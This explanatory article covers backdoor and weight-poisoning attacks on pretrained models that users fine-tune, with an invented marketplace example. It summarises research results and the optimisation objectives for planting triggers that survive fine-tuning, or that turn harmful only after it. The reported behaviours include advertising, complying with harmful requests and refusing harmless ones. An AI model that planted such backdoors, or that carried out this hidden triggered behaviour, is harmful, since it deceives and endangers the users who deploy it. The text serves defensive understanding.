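# Attacks on users who fine-tune third-party models, and how to check models and datasets for tampering

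## Who fine-tunes borrowed models, and what an attacker can change

Fine-tuning means training an existing machine-learning model further on a smaller dataset so that it can do a particular job. A model consists of a network design and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small language model can have hundreds of millions of weights, and finding good values for them from a random start takes a very large dataset and many processors. Most people who need a model have neither, so they start from a *pretrained model*, which somebody else has trained on a large dataset and published, and fine-tune it on perhaps a few thousand examples. The model comes from a stranger, and often the examples do too. An attacker who alters either one before the user gets it can change how the fine-tuned model behaves.

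Much of this exchange takes place on *model hubs*, public sites where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) describes Hugging Face as the main one since 2019. In late 2026 Hugging Face's *Models* page listed about 3.2 million models. In its review of 2025, Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 500,000 public datasets.

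The typical downloaded model is small, with a median of 406 million weights in 2025, although automated downloads inflate the counts for small models. Models from independent developers made up 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of these developers compress or adapt models that companies released first, so several parties may have handled a file before the user downloads it. The 200 most popular models account for almost half of all downloads, and about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. Tampering with a popular model would reach many people, and an obscure one may never have been carefully examined.

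### One team's route from download to deployment

In an invented example, two people run an online marketplace for second-hand bicycles and want software that flags scam messages between buyers and sellers. They own one graphics card and have 3,000 messages, each labelled "scam" or "genuine", with 1,000 from their own site and 2,000 from a public dataset.

The team downloads a language model with about 400 million weights. An account they don't know published it as a compact version of a well-known company's model. These weights are the first part of the project that somebody else controls. The team will use the model as an *encoder*, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and add a small new layer that turns those numbers into a verdict. Altering weights before others download them, so that models built on them misbehave, is called *weight poisoning*. NIST (2025), the US standards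 institute, uses the broader term "model poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks on AI.

A malicious model file can run an attacker's code on the user's computer as soon as it is loaded, before any training starts. Some models come with scripts that run on loading, and some file formats can themselves contain executable code.

Next the team chooses how to train. *Full fine-tuning* may change every weight. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight (for the weight, its gradient and two running averages that the training algorithm keeps), so 400 million weights take about 6.4 gigabytes plus working space, which fits on one card. A model of 8 billion weights would need 128 gigabytes, so at that size people usually keep the original weights fixed and train an *adapter*, a small set of added weights. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where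 *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, and trains only those two. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 weights and an adapter of rank 8, training changes 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. Adapters are small enough to share easily, so the team might start from one that another user trained on customer messages, which would add another file from a stranger.

The 2,000 public messages are the last input that comes from outside. *Data poisoning* means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them misbehaves, and it requires no access to the model.

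The team trains on 2,500 messages and holds back 500 for a test. The share of ordinary messages that the model classifies correctly is its *clean accuracy*. If it looks good, they deploy the system, and anyone with an account can then send it text. An attacker could use this access to activate a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that they planted and that appears only under a condition they chose. This condition is called the *trigger*, and it is usually a word, a phrase or an image pattern in the input. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. Test data here includes messages sent to the deployed system, so a public message form gives an attacker control of some of it.

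The team doesn't have much *provenance* for any of these files, meaning a record of who made the file, from what, and whether it has changed since. They have an account name and a description that the account's owner wrote.

### Why scarce computing power and data create the exposure

The bicycle team cannot discard doubtful weights and train its own model, as a company with a large cluster could. In *BadNets*, an early demonstration of backdoors in neural networks, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) wrote that training from scratch could take weeks on many processors, while fine-tuning could take a few hours on one. Hardware has improved since, but models have also grown.

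Having few examples also makes testing less reliable. If the model gets 95% of the 500 held-back messages right, the margin of sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so slight damage to accuracy would go unnoticed. A backdoor is even harder to catch this way. If the trigger is a word that occurs in one ordinary message in 10,000, there is only about a 5% chance that any of the 500 contains it. Even then, the one wrong answer it caused would be mixed in with about 25 ordinary mistakes.

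Fine-tuning also makes only small changes to the model. Three passes over 2,500 messages, in batches of 32, come to roughly 235 small updates. Each update corrects errors on the messages in its batch, so if no message contains the trigger, no update is aimed at removing the backdoor, though it may fade anyway because the same weights serve many purposes. If the user trains an adapter, the borrowed weights don't change at all. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jain and colleagues in which fine-tuning often amounted to a "minimal local transformation" laid over abilities that the model still had underneath. Fine-tuning is cheap because it keeps most of what the pretrained model already does, and a planted behaviour may survive it for the same reason.

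### What an attacker may want

The attacker in the bicycle case might be a fraudster who wants scam messages to pass as genuine whenever they include an odd phrase. This attacker wants a wrong answer on cue, and a backdoor suits that goal well. Researchers measure the attack by its *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears (some papers write "label flip rate"). If 97 of 100 scam messages with the phrase pass as genuine, the rate is 97%. The attacker wants a high rate and unchanged clean accuracy. A variant called targeted poisoning needs no trigger and aims at one particular input.

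An attacker may instead want the model to misbehave in general. The team's test would probably catch an attack that simply lowers accuracy, but subtler attacks damage qualities that the test does not measure. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, mention attacks that make a model less fair and attacks that make it slower and increase its energy use, both of which leave accuracy intact. Li and colleagues describe how an attack may make a chatbot less likely to refuse harmful requests, or make it refuse harmless ones, without any trigger. Testing the model before fine-tuning would also miss a *fine-tuning-activated attack*, which is weight poisoning that stays dormant in the published model and takes effect after the user fine-tunes it.

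A third motive is data theft. The team's 1,000 private messages contain names, prices and perhaps addresses. An attacker can prepare weights so that the fine-tuned model leaks more than usual about its training data, such as whether it included a certain message, and then query the deployed system to extract this information.

Taking control of the team's computer involves less machine learning than the attacker's other goals. The attacker needs only code that runs when the team loads the model, and the model's quality hardly matters. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to conventional cybersecurity, though its list of attacker capabilities includes control of a learning algorithm's source code.

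### What the attacker can know

An attacker who poisons a pretrained model must do so before the user starts fine-tuning it. The attacker publishes the model without knowing who will download it or for what purpose, but can find out or guess some details of the user's setup more easily than others.

| Part of the team's work | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do about the gap |
|---|---|---|
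| The pretrained model | Everything, if the attacker published it; otherwise a guess | Prepare for several popular models |
| The 2,000 public messages | Everything, if the attacker guesses which dataset the team will pick | Use a similar dataset |
| The 1,000 private messages | At most the likely subject | Rehearse on other data of the same kind |
| Training method, learning rate, number of passes | Nothing certain, though common defaults are a fair guess | Rehearse under many settings |
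| Tests before deployment | Probably a check of accuracy | Keep clean accuracy high |

The attacker doesn't know the user's fine-tuning data, so they rehearse on other data, called a *proxy dataset* (or "surrogate" in some papers). How closely the proxy resembles the user's data is one of the conditions to look for in any reported result.

Attackers can often guess which pretrained model a victim will use. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out that most users start from a few standard public models, so an attacker who poisons only data can prepare for a whole collection of them at once. Many users still start from the same models. Constellation Research, citing Hugging Face figures, reports 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. However, Goldblum and colleagues also report that one family of data-poisoning methods,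 which disguises poisoned examples by making their internal representations match a chosen target, is brittle when the attacker does not know the victim's network design and training settings.

Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows next to nothing, and gray-box in between. White-box experiments are common and are a sensible way to stress-test a defence. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) describe the white-box setting as a worst-case analysis that does not always represent practice. Anyone who reads these experiments as forecasts will overestimate what a stranger could do to the bicycle team, unless the attack also works with a proxy dataset and unfamiliar settings.

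### Three training scenarios, and BadNets

Cinà and colleagues distinguish three settings in which poisoning can happen. In *training from scratch*, the user controls the training and starts from random weights, but collects data from outside. In *fine-tuning*, the user downloads a pretrained model, whose encoder supplies a feature mapping φ, and trains a classifier *f* on its features with collected data. In *outsourced training*, the user gives the data to a third party, which trains both φ and *f* and returns the model, and the user can only check its accuracy.

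The bicycle team belongs to the fine-tuning scenario, but the survey's account of that scenario has the attacker acting through the training data. A publisher who poisons the weights has the powers of the third party in outsourced training, at least over φ, and loses them once the user starts to train. Weight poisoning therefore falls between the two scenarios, and it is an open question how much of the attacker's work the user's own training undoes.

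Gu and colleagues were among the first to test that question. They describe an attacker with two aims. The fine-tuned model must be highly accurate on the user's own validation data, or the user will reject it. It must also respond to any input containing the trigger differently than a model the user had fine-tuned from untampered weights.

They built a network that sorted US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and trained it partly on mislabeled pictures to which a small image, about the size of a Post-it note, had been added as a trigger. In the version relevant here, the wrong labels were chosen at random. When the trigger was a yellow square, the network classified only 1.3% of the marked signs correctly, against 86.4% of clean ones. Then, acting as the user, they kept the lower layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the last three layers from scratch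 on clean pictures of Swedish signs.

The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network built from untampered weights, so checking accuracy on clean signs would not have revealed the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the untampered network. The backdoor had survived but was much weaker. The researchers then amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger before "publishing" the US network again. Accuracy on Swedish signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the untampered network, which is the 25% drop the paper is known for. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. A user might have noticed this by comparing the network with an untampered version, but someone who downloads a single model has no such version to compare.

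The experiment favoured the attacker in one respect, because the user did not change the layers that held the trigger detector. Full fine-tuning, which updates every layer, is harder for a backdoor to survive.

### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

BadNets is a controlled experiment in which the researchers made the poisoned model and also acted as its victim. Such experiments can show that an attack works with a given model, dataset and training method, but not how often anyone attempts it. Results also do not always carry over to other models. When Li and colleagues ran published attacks under the same conditions, methods that edit weights directly were less effective on recent open models than on the earlier models where they had succeeded.

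Tests of a detector measure how often it misses tampered models and how often it flags untampered ones. Both error rates apply to the attacks in the test collection, but an attacker who knows the detector can look for an attack that the collection doesn't include.

A proof that no inspection of a certain kind can guarantee a clean model applies even to attacks that nobody has built yet, as long as its assumptions hold. There are few proofs that a defence works. NIST notes that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography sometimes offers, and that people adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice.

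Scans of public hubs examine files that real people uploaded, so one confirmed malicious file shows that somebody has tried an attack. A scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that nobody has, because a scanner for malicious code doesn't detect poisoned weights. Surveys of practitioners can estimate how many people fine-tune third-party models and which checks they say they make. They are a poor guide to how many have been attacked, because people can't report backdoors they never noticed.

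## Experiments on backdoors that survive the user's fine-tuning

When a neural network trains on a new task, the updates can overwrite weights that an earlier task relied on, an effect known as *catastrophic forgetting*. This can erase a planted backdoor just as it can erase anything else the network has learned. Anyone who publishes a poisoned model therefore has to design the backdoor to survive later training on data they may never see.

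Some features of fine-tuning help backdoors survive. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each word or word fragment. Fine-tuning barely changes an embedding unless its word appears in the user's data, so a rare trigger word keeps roughly the embedding that the attacker gave it. The early layers of a network, which extract general features, also tend to change less than the later ones. Other features of fine-tuning weaken backdoors. The user normally adds a new output layer with random starting values, which removes any direct link between the trigger and a particular output. The layers between the embedding and the output process every input, so each update changes them even if the trigger is absent.

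### Planning for the user's training

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem with two levels. Let θ be the published weights and FT(θ) the weights after the user has fine-tuned them. The fine-tuning loss *F* measures errors on the user's task. The poisoning loss *P* measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present. The attacker wants the weights

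θ* = arg min *P*(FT(θ)),

which means the published weights whose fine-tuned version has the lowest poisoning loss. The attacker also needs clean accuracy to hold up.

Solving this directly would mean running the user's whole training process for every candidate θ. A simpler approach is plain poisoning, in which the attacker trains the model on examples with the trigger until *P*(θ) is low and then publishes it, without accounting for the user's later fine-tuning.

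The researchers' shortcut was to look at a single step of the user's training. A gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases. One step with learning rate η moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇*F*, and for a small step the poisoning loss changes by approximately

*P*(θ − η∇*F*) − *P*(θ) ≈ −η (∇*P* · ∇*F*).

The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. If the inner product is negative, the user's step raises the poisoning loss and weakens the backdoor.

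Suppose a model has only two weights, with a poisoning gradient of (1, −2) and a fine-tuning gradient of (1, 1). The inner product is 1 − 2 = −1, so a fine-tuning step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the poisoning loss by about 0.1. If the attacker can find other weights where the poisoning gradient is (2, −1), the inner product becomes +1 and the same step lowers the poisoning loss by about 0.1. The user's training then strengthens the backdoor, even though the user's data never contains the trigger.

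The improved method adds a penalty to the poisoning loss whenever the inner product is negative, which pushes the attacker's training towards weights where the two goals don't conflict. An attacker without the user's data estimates ∇*F* from a proxy dataset. The approximation behind the penalty holds only for one small step from the published weights. After a few hundred updates, the weights and both gradients have changed, and the penalty no longer guarantees anything.

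The researchers also tried a technique they call embedding surgery. Before poisoning, they replaced the embeddings of the rare trigger words with an average of the embeddings of words associated with the verdict they wanted, such as words of praise in a film review.

### What happened with a proxy dataset

Kurita and colleagues tested all this on BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights. Acting as the user, they fine-tuned every weight on one of three tasks, with three passes over the training data: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, detecting toxic posts, and detecting spam. In some runs the attacker had the user's dataset, and in others only a proxy for it.

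The improved method helped most clearly on the sentiment task with IMDb film reviews as the proxy. Plain poisoning reached an attack success rate of only 14.5% and lowered clean accuracy to 83.1%, compared with 92.9% for an untampered model. A user would probably notice a loss of almost ten points. With the gradient penalty, the success rate rose to 99.8% and clean accuracy to 92.7%. The untampered model misclassified 4.2% of the negative reviews with trigger words, which is the baseline for these success rates.

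IMDb was the exception among the proxies. When the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews instead, plain poisoning also reached 100% and the penalty raised clean accuracy by only a point or two, so how much an attacker needs the penalty depends on the proxy.

The spam results matter more to a team like the bicycle marketplace, and they are much worse for the attacker. When the attacker used a different spam collection as the proxy, the penalty and embedding surgery together got 60.5% of spam emails through, with 30 trigger words inserted into each email. The model's score on clean emails (macro F1, which gives the spam and non-spam classes equal weight) fell from 99.0 to 68.8, so low that hardly anyone would deploy the filter. Even an attacker with the user's exact dataset got only 57.8% through, though with almost no damage to the clean score. The researchers suggest that spam is hard to disguise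 because the emails repeat obvious signals, such as offers to get rich quickly.

The researchers then raised the user's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the batch size from 32 to 8. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, on the sentiment task.

| Attacker's data | User's settings | Plain poisoning | With gradient penalty | With penalty and embedding surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
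| The user's own dataset | Original | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The user's own dataset | Changed | 39.5 | 50.5 | 63.1 |
| IMDb reviews | Original | 14.5 | 99.8 | 100 |
| IMDb reviews | Changed | 10.3 | 29.6 | 52.8 |
| Yelp reviews | Original | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Yelp reviews | Changed | 25.5 | 14.3 | 50.0 |
| Amazon reviews | Original | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Amazon reviews | Changed | 14.7 | 10.3 | 55.8 |

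Under the changed settings, the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 29.6%, mostly because of the higher learning rate. In tests with the user's own dataset and the strongest method, raising the learning rate alone cut the success rate to 65.0%, while using a smaller batch alone left it at 99.7%. Poisoning the model under the changed settings did not restore the attack's success. The changed settings also lowered an untampered model's accuracy by two points. Even a 50% success rate is harmful if a fraudster can send the message twice with different wording.

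Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, traced part of the weakness to which layers hold the backdoor. Ordinary poisoning calculates its loss from the final layer's output, so it mostly changes the late layers, which fine-tuning also changes most. Their method calculates a poisoning loss at every layer, which plants the backdoor in the early layers too. When they fine-tuned at an even higher learning rate of 0.0001, with IMDb as the proxy, the layerwise backdoor succeeded 51.0% of the time, compared with 16.0% for the gradient penalty without embedding surgery and 8.9% for an untampered model.

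This gain in durability did not carry over to every dataset. A single trigger word has less influence in a long text, and full IMDb reviews average 230 words. When the user fine-tuned on these reviews and the attacker had only short film reviews as a proxy, one trigger succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the untampered model.

### Backdoors that need no knowledge of the task

The attacks so far assume that the attacker knows the user's task, such as classifying sentiment or spam. An attacker who wants to reach every user of a popular model can target the encoder's output instead of a predicted label.

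Let *g* be the new layer that the user adds on top of the encoder. If the encoder outputs the same vector *v* for any text that contains the trigger, the verdict on those texts is always *g*(*v*). The attacker can't know in advance which verdict that will be, because *g* starts from random values and learns from the user's data. But anyone who can query the deployed system can try the trigger and find out. Planting several triggers, each with its own vector, makes it more likely that one of them produces the verdict the attacker wants.

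Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, built such an attack, NeuBA, by adding this goal to ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned the poisoned models on three text and three image tasks, each with two classes. With BERT, success rates ranged from 91.9% to 100%, and clean accuracy on the sentiment task was 93.2%, compared with 93.6% for an untampered model. On the image tasks, most success rates were 100%.

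These figures overstate how well a typical trigger works, because the researchers planted six triggers and reported the best success rate for each verdict. The best rate is still relevant to an attacker who can test all six on the deployed system. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, downloaded the poisoned model that the NeuBA team had published and measured each trigger separately. One succeeded 98.7% of the time, but the average over all six was 31.0%.

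The paper's own attack also ties triggers to fixed vectors, but it uses a frozen copy of the original model during training. On clean text, the poisoned model is trained to reproduce the copy's outputs. On text with a trigger, only the output that classifiers normally read has to move to the fixed vector. In the same comparison, this version averaged 78.3%. It also worked on five other language models besides BERT. The triggers could reach a smaller share of the classes in tasks that had more of them. With eight triggers and a better choice of vectors, the attacker could force an average of 95% of the classes in a news task with four classes, but 67.8% in a task with nine.

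Shen and colleagues also varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 512,000 product reviews. Most triggers kept their strength on the smaller sets, began to weaken at about 128,000 examples, and no longer worked at 512,000. Extra passes over the same data had much less effect. Over 25 passes, most triggers weakened at first and then levelled off. This is a problem for users with little data, who can easily run more passes but can't easily get another 100,000 labelled messages. Most of the classification datasets the researchers looked at on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples.

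The evidence is less clear on which triggers last. Zhang and colleagues found that triggers which occurred in the fine-tuning data did much worse than rare ones, with an average success rate below 20% on spam detection. Shen and colleagues found that frequency mattered little. In their tests, even one of the most common English words survived as a trigger, while words that express praise or disappointment faded when the user trained a sentiment classifier. The two experiments used different attacks and different measures of success, so they don't settle the question. Fine-tuning may erode a trigger mainly when training on the task pushes the model to change how it treats that word.

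*BadPre*, by Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), also needs no knowledge of the task, but it doesn't use a fixed vector. BERT learns by filling in missing words, and the attackers trained it to fill in random wrong words whenever the trigger appeared. The aim is to make the encoder's output useless to the user's classifier. Across ten tasks, performance on text without the trigger mostly fell by less than 1%. With a trigger, accuracy on film reviews dropped from 92.2% to 51.3%, and the score for finding names in text fell from 87.95 to 40.94 out of 100.

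An accuracy of 51% on a task with two roughly equal classes is about what a model would get by guessing or always giving the same answer, without using the text. The attacker has disrupted the system but can't reliably produce a particular verdict, so the attack would be more useful for sabotage than for fraud. A variant that trained BERT to answer with antonyms had almost no effect after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in the same contexts, so the substitution hardly changes what the encoder has learned.

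The most durable of these attacks works on images. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, argue that earlier triggers fade because nothing in the user's data resembles them. Their attack, TransTroj, first creates a trigger by slightly adjusting every pixel of a picture, so that even an untampered encoder gives the picture an output similar to that of a target class, such as dogs. The attackers then alter the encoder's weights to bring the two outputs closer together. When the user later trains on real pictures of dogs, those pictures help to preserve the association between the trigger and the class.

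The researchers fine-tuned three image models on six tasks for 20 passes over the data. TransTroj's success rate was between 91% and 100% in all 18 combinations of model and task. The researchers also extended NeuBA to tasks with many classes, where its success rate ranged from about 3% to 82%. On one task, it fell from 97.33% after the second pass to 46.32% after the twelfth. However, TransTroj's results overstate its reach. It can make the model output the target class only if the user's task includes that class, and the attacker has to edit the whole digital image, so a sticker on a real object would not work. Part of the effect also comes from the trigger resembling the target class even before anyone tampers with the model.

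### Backdoors that faded, and one outside the weights

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of planting a backdoor under the same conditions. They trained models on 19,829 pictures of German traffic signs, then fine-tuned them, as a user would, on Belgian signs from a dataset of only 3,158 pictures. The backdoor planted by poisoning the training data, as in BadNets, faded slowly. The one planted by editing a finished model's weights by hand disappeared after a single pass over the Belgian signs. Fine-tuning did not remove the third backdoor, which was planted by changing the network's design and leaving the weights alone.

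The third attack adds a connection that carries the original image past the normal layers to a later point in the network. Along this connection, a fixed calculation checks for a small chequered pattern. It outputs almost nothing for ordinary pictures, but when the pattern is present it outputs very large numbers that overwhelm the signals from the normal layers. Training can't remove the calculation because it contains no adjustable weights. In another test, the researchers discarded all the weights and trained the network from scratch to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities, and the trigger still reduced its accuracy to chance.

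This backdoor is durable, but it causes wrong answers without letting the attacker choose them. The researchers describe how a less symmetrical design might give the attacker that choice. Anyone who reads the code that defines the network and questions why the raw image bypasses most of the layers can also find the backdoor. A user who loads the downloaded weights into a standard, trusted implementation of the design would not get the extra connection.

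Other backdoors had looked durable only because the user in the experiment left most of the model unchanged. The *latent backdoor*, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2019, ties the trigger to the internal representation of a target class. According to Shen and colleagues, its designers tested it on users who retrained only the last few layers, so its success is weak evidence that it would survive full fine-tuning. BadEncoder, an attack on image encoders, works well when the user keeps the encoder fixed, but when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, its success rate fell below 10% in 13 of 18 combinations. In one of these, a task with ten equally common classes, the success rate was 9.81%, which is about chance.

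Changing the type of task can also defeat a backdoor. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, point out that an image classifier uses the whole image, so with ordinary poisoning it learns to associate the target class with the trigger and its background together. An object detector must classify one small region, where the association with the trigger alone is weak. To address this, they train the model on triggers without any background and give the triggers textures typical of the target class.

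### Attempts to clean a model

Several methods are designed to remove backdoors, which fine-tuning does only by accident. A user can apply some of them to any model, even if they have no particular reason to suspect it. Their usefulness depends on how much accuracy the model loses and whether the user can tell if the backdoor is gone.

*Fine-pruning* switches off neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that a backdoor uses parts of the network that ordinary data doesn't. The user then fine-tunes the model again to recover lost accuracy. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it was the best of three defences against NeuBA. With BERT on the sentiment task, it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 8.7% for one label and from 93.0% to 12.5% for the other, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. It was less reliable on images. In a waste-sorting task, the attack still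 succeeded 82.1% of the time for one of the two labels.

The test gave the defender an advantage that real users lack. The researchers tried pruning between 10% and 60% of the neurons and chose the share that best resisted the attack without hurting clean accuracy. A user who doesn't know the trigger can measure clean accuracy but not resistance to the attack, so they can't tell whether they have pruned enough neurons.

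Fine-pruning did worse against the other attacks. Shen and colleagues had to prune 30% of the neurons before most of their triggers weakened, and by then clean accuracy had dropped from 98.35% to 89.45%. Pruning half the channels left TransTroj with a success rate of 89.59% and reduced accuracy from 88.33% to 76.73%. Resetting the last few layers to random values before fine-tuning also lowers accuracy. Wang and colleagues had to reset four layers of an 18-layer network to bring TransTroj's success rate down to 32.92%, and accuracy fell by almost nine points.

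In *distillation*, the suspect model learns to imitate a second network, the teacher, on clean data. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that matches which parts of the input the two networks attend to. It cut the attack's success rate for one verdict on toxic posts from 99.9% to 10.7%, but success rates for sentiment and spam stayed between 98.6% and 100%. A small team would also need a trustworthy teacher, and if it had one, it might prefer to use that model directly.

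More recent work has tried to make models unlearn their backdoors. A defender who knows the trigger can do this fairly easily by training the model on texts in which the trigger appears and nothing unusual follows. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearning one known trigger also removes others the defender doesn't know about. The experiments used six language models of about 1 to 8 billion weights, with up to eight backdoors in each. Some backdoors switched the output to French or German, some changed its mood or capitalization, and two made the model produce a fixed sentence.

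Unlearning one backdoor suppressed some of the others. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor or the ones that affected capital letters also disabled the French one. But the two backdoors with fixed sentences still had success rates close to 100% on average after other kinds were removed. The researchers compared how each removal changed the model's internal activity, and found that removing one backdoor tends to suppress another when the two removals require similar changes. They suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's.

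That hope depends on the attacker's backdoor resembling one of the defender's, which nobody can check without first finding the attacker's backdoor. The method also suits large developers better than small users. Each removal took 20 training steps, which updated every weight and, at the experiment's batch size, used about 84 million word fragments of text in total.

In a control run from the same experiment, which is more relevant to ordinary users, Bouger and colleagues gave the Llama model the same amount of training on clean web text without triggers. This removed none of the backdoors. The run was short compared with pretraining, and a user's task may differ more from the original training than web text does. Still, the result is recent evidence, from a model far larger than BERT, that training on clean data alone may leave a backdoor intact.

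### Users whom the experiments leave out

In all these experiments the researchers chose the user's learning rate, batch size and number of passes, usually from standard recipes that an attacker could also look up. A success rate of 99.8% applies to a user who follows the same recipe, and the fall to 29.6% shows how much the result can change when the user doesn't. These tests can't give the odds of the attack succeeding against a randomly chosen user, which depend on how users actually set up their training and how well the attack works under each setup.

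For a team like the bicycle marketplace's, however, the size of the dataset suggests that a backdoor would survive. Its 2,500 training messages are at the low end of the range that Shen and colleagues tested, where most triggers kept their strength. The messages are also short, which helps a trigger work. But the team's task is close to spam detection, where the early attacks did worst. No experiment described here combines these conditions, and one can't combine results from different papers to predict the outcome, since some report the share of verdicts that change and others report how many copies of the trigger it takes to change one.

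Most of the attacks on text targeted BERT and models of similar age. BERT has about 110 million weights, fewer than the typical model people download today, but the difference isn't large enough to make the results irrelevant. A more serious doubt comes from the 2026 comparison by Li, Liu and colleagues, in which direct edits to the weights worked less well on recent models. The tests also mostly involved classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. An attacker has different goals when a user fine-tunes a model to write replies to customers, and the success rates for classifiers don't transfer to that case.

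The experiments on language models also did not test adapters, since they fine-tuned the whole model. A backdoor planted in the weights should last longer if the user trains only an adapter and leaves those weights unchanged. But the adapter also changes the network's activations, which could weaken the response to a trigger even though the poisoned weights stay the same.

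## Experiments on models that turn harmful only after fine-tuning

The backdoors described so far are already active when the attacker publishes the model, so a test that included the trigger would expose them. In a fine-tuning-activated attack, the harmful behaviour stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model, so testing the model before then would not expose it.

This matters because many users rely on tests that somebody else ran. Suppose the bicycle team wants a second model to write replies to customers. They pick a chatbot from a model hub, partly because it scores well on public safety benchmarks, and fine-tune it on their old support emails. The benchmarks were run on the published weights, which fine-tuning has since changed. If the team checks only whether the replies answer customers' questions, nobody tests the safety of the model that customers use.

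### Rehearsing the user's training

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, built an attack of this kind for language models. Like Kurita and colleagues, they look for published weights θ that give a low poisoning loss *P*(FT(θ)) after the user's fine-tuning. They add the requirement that θ itself must look harmless. The attacker minimises a sum of three parts:

*a* · *D*(θ) + *b* · *P*(FT(θ)) + *c* · *P*(θ + ε).

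The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each part counts. *D*(θ) measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary text differ from those of a well-behaved reference model. Keeping it low makes the published model behave normally and preserves most of its abilities.

The second part simulates the user's fine-tuning. At each step of training the model, the attacker makes a temporary copy, fine-tunes it briefly on a general public dataset, and measures how far the copy is from misbehaving as planned. They then adjust the original model to reduce that gap and discard the copy.

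It takes a lot of computation to work out exactly how changing the original model would affect the copy after dozens of fine-tuning updates. The researchers avoid this by assuming that fine-tuning shifts the weights by about the same amount wherever it starts. Suppose a model has a single weight, published at 1.0, and the attacker's simulated fine-tuning moves it to 1.3 in the copy. If the copy would misbehave more reliably at 1.35, the attacker raises the published weight to 1.05 and expects the user's training to move it to about 1.35.

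The third part adds random numbers ε to the weights and trains the model to misbehave with these altered weights too. The attacker can't predict exactly how the user's training will change the weights, so they prepare the model to turn harmful after many different small changes to the harmless published weights.

The attack needs the rehearsal, and the random changes make it much stronger. In one test, the attacker wanted a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to advertise a brand after the user had fine-tuned it on medical questions. With all three parts of the attack, 40.1% of the replies contained the advertisement. Without the random changes the share was 11.9%, and without the rehearsal it was 0.2%. When the attacker rehearsed only one step of the user's training, the share was 0.5%.

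### Results on four ordinary datasets

Gloaguen and colleagues tampered with two Llama-3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, and with Phi-2, a Microsoft model of similar size. They then fine-tuned every weight, as a user would, for 2,000 steps on each of four ordinary datasets. They tested three harmful behaviours: advertising a brand, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared, in percent, for some of the models.

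| Model and behaviour | Version | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After programming | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, advertising | Untampered | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Phi-2, advertising | Tampered | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3B, harmful compliance | Untampered | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3B, harmful compliance | Tampered | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
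| Phi-2, refusing harmless requests | Untampered | 2.6 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 6.3 | not tested |
| Phi-2, refusing harmless requests | Tampered | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 | not tested |

Before fine-tuning, the tampered models were hard to distinguish from untampered ones. Afterwards, their behaviour depended heavily on the dataset. Phi-2 advertised in almost two thirds of its replies after training on mathematics, but in only 0.6% after training on general instructions. The general dataset trains a model to give normal answers to everyday questions like those in the advertising test, which directly counteracts the planted behaviour, whereas training on mathematics problems leaves it intact.

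The untampered models are an essential control because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's safety training without any attacker, as Li and colleagues also found in their 2026 comparison. After training on programming examples, the tampered Llama model complied with 89.9% of harmful requests and the untampered one with 42.7%. The tampering therefore accounts for about 47 percentage points of the tampered model's compliance rate, and for about 70 points after training on mathematics. The control hardly matters for advertising, because models almost never start advertising a brand without tampering.

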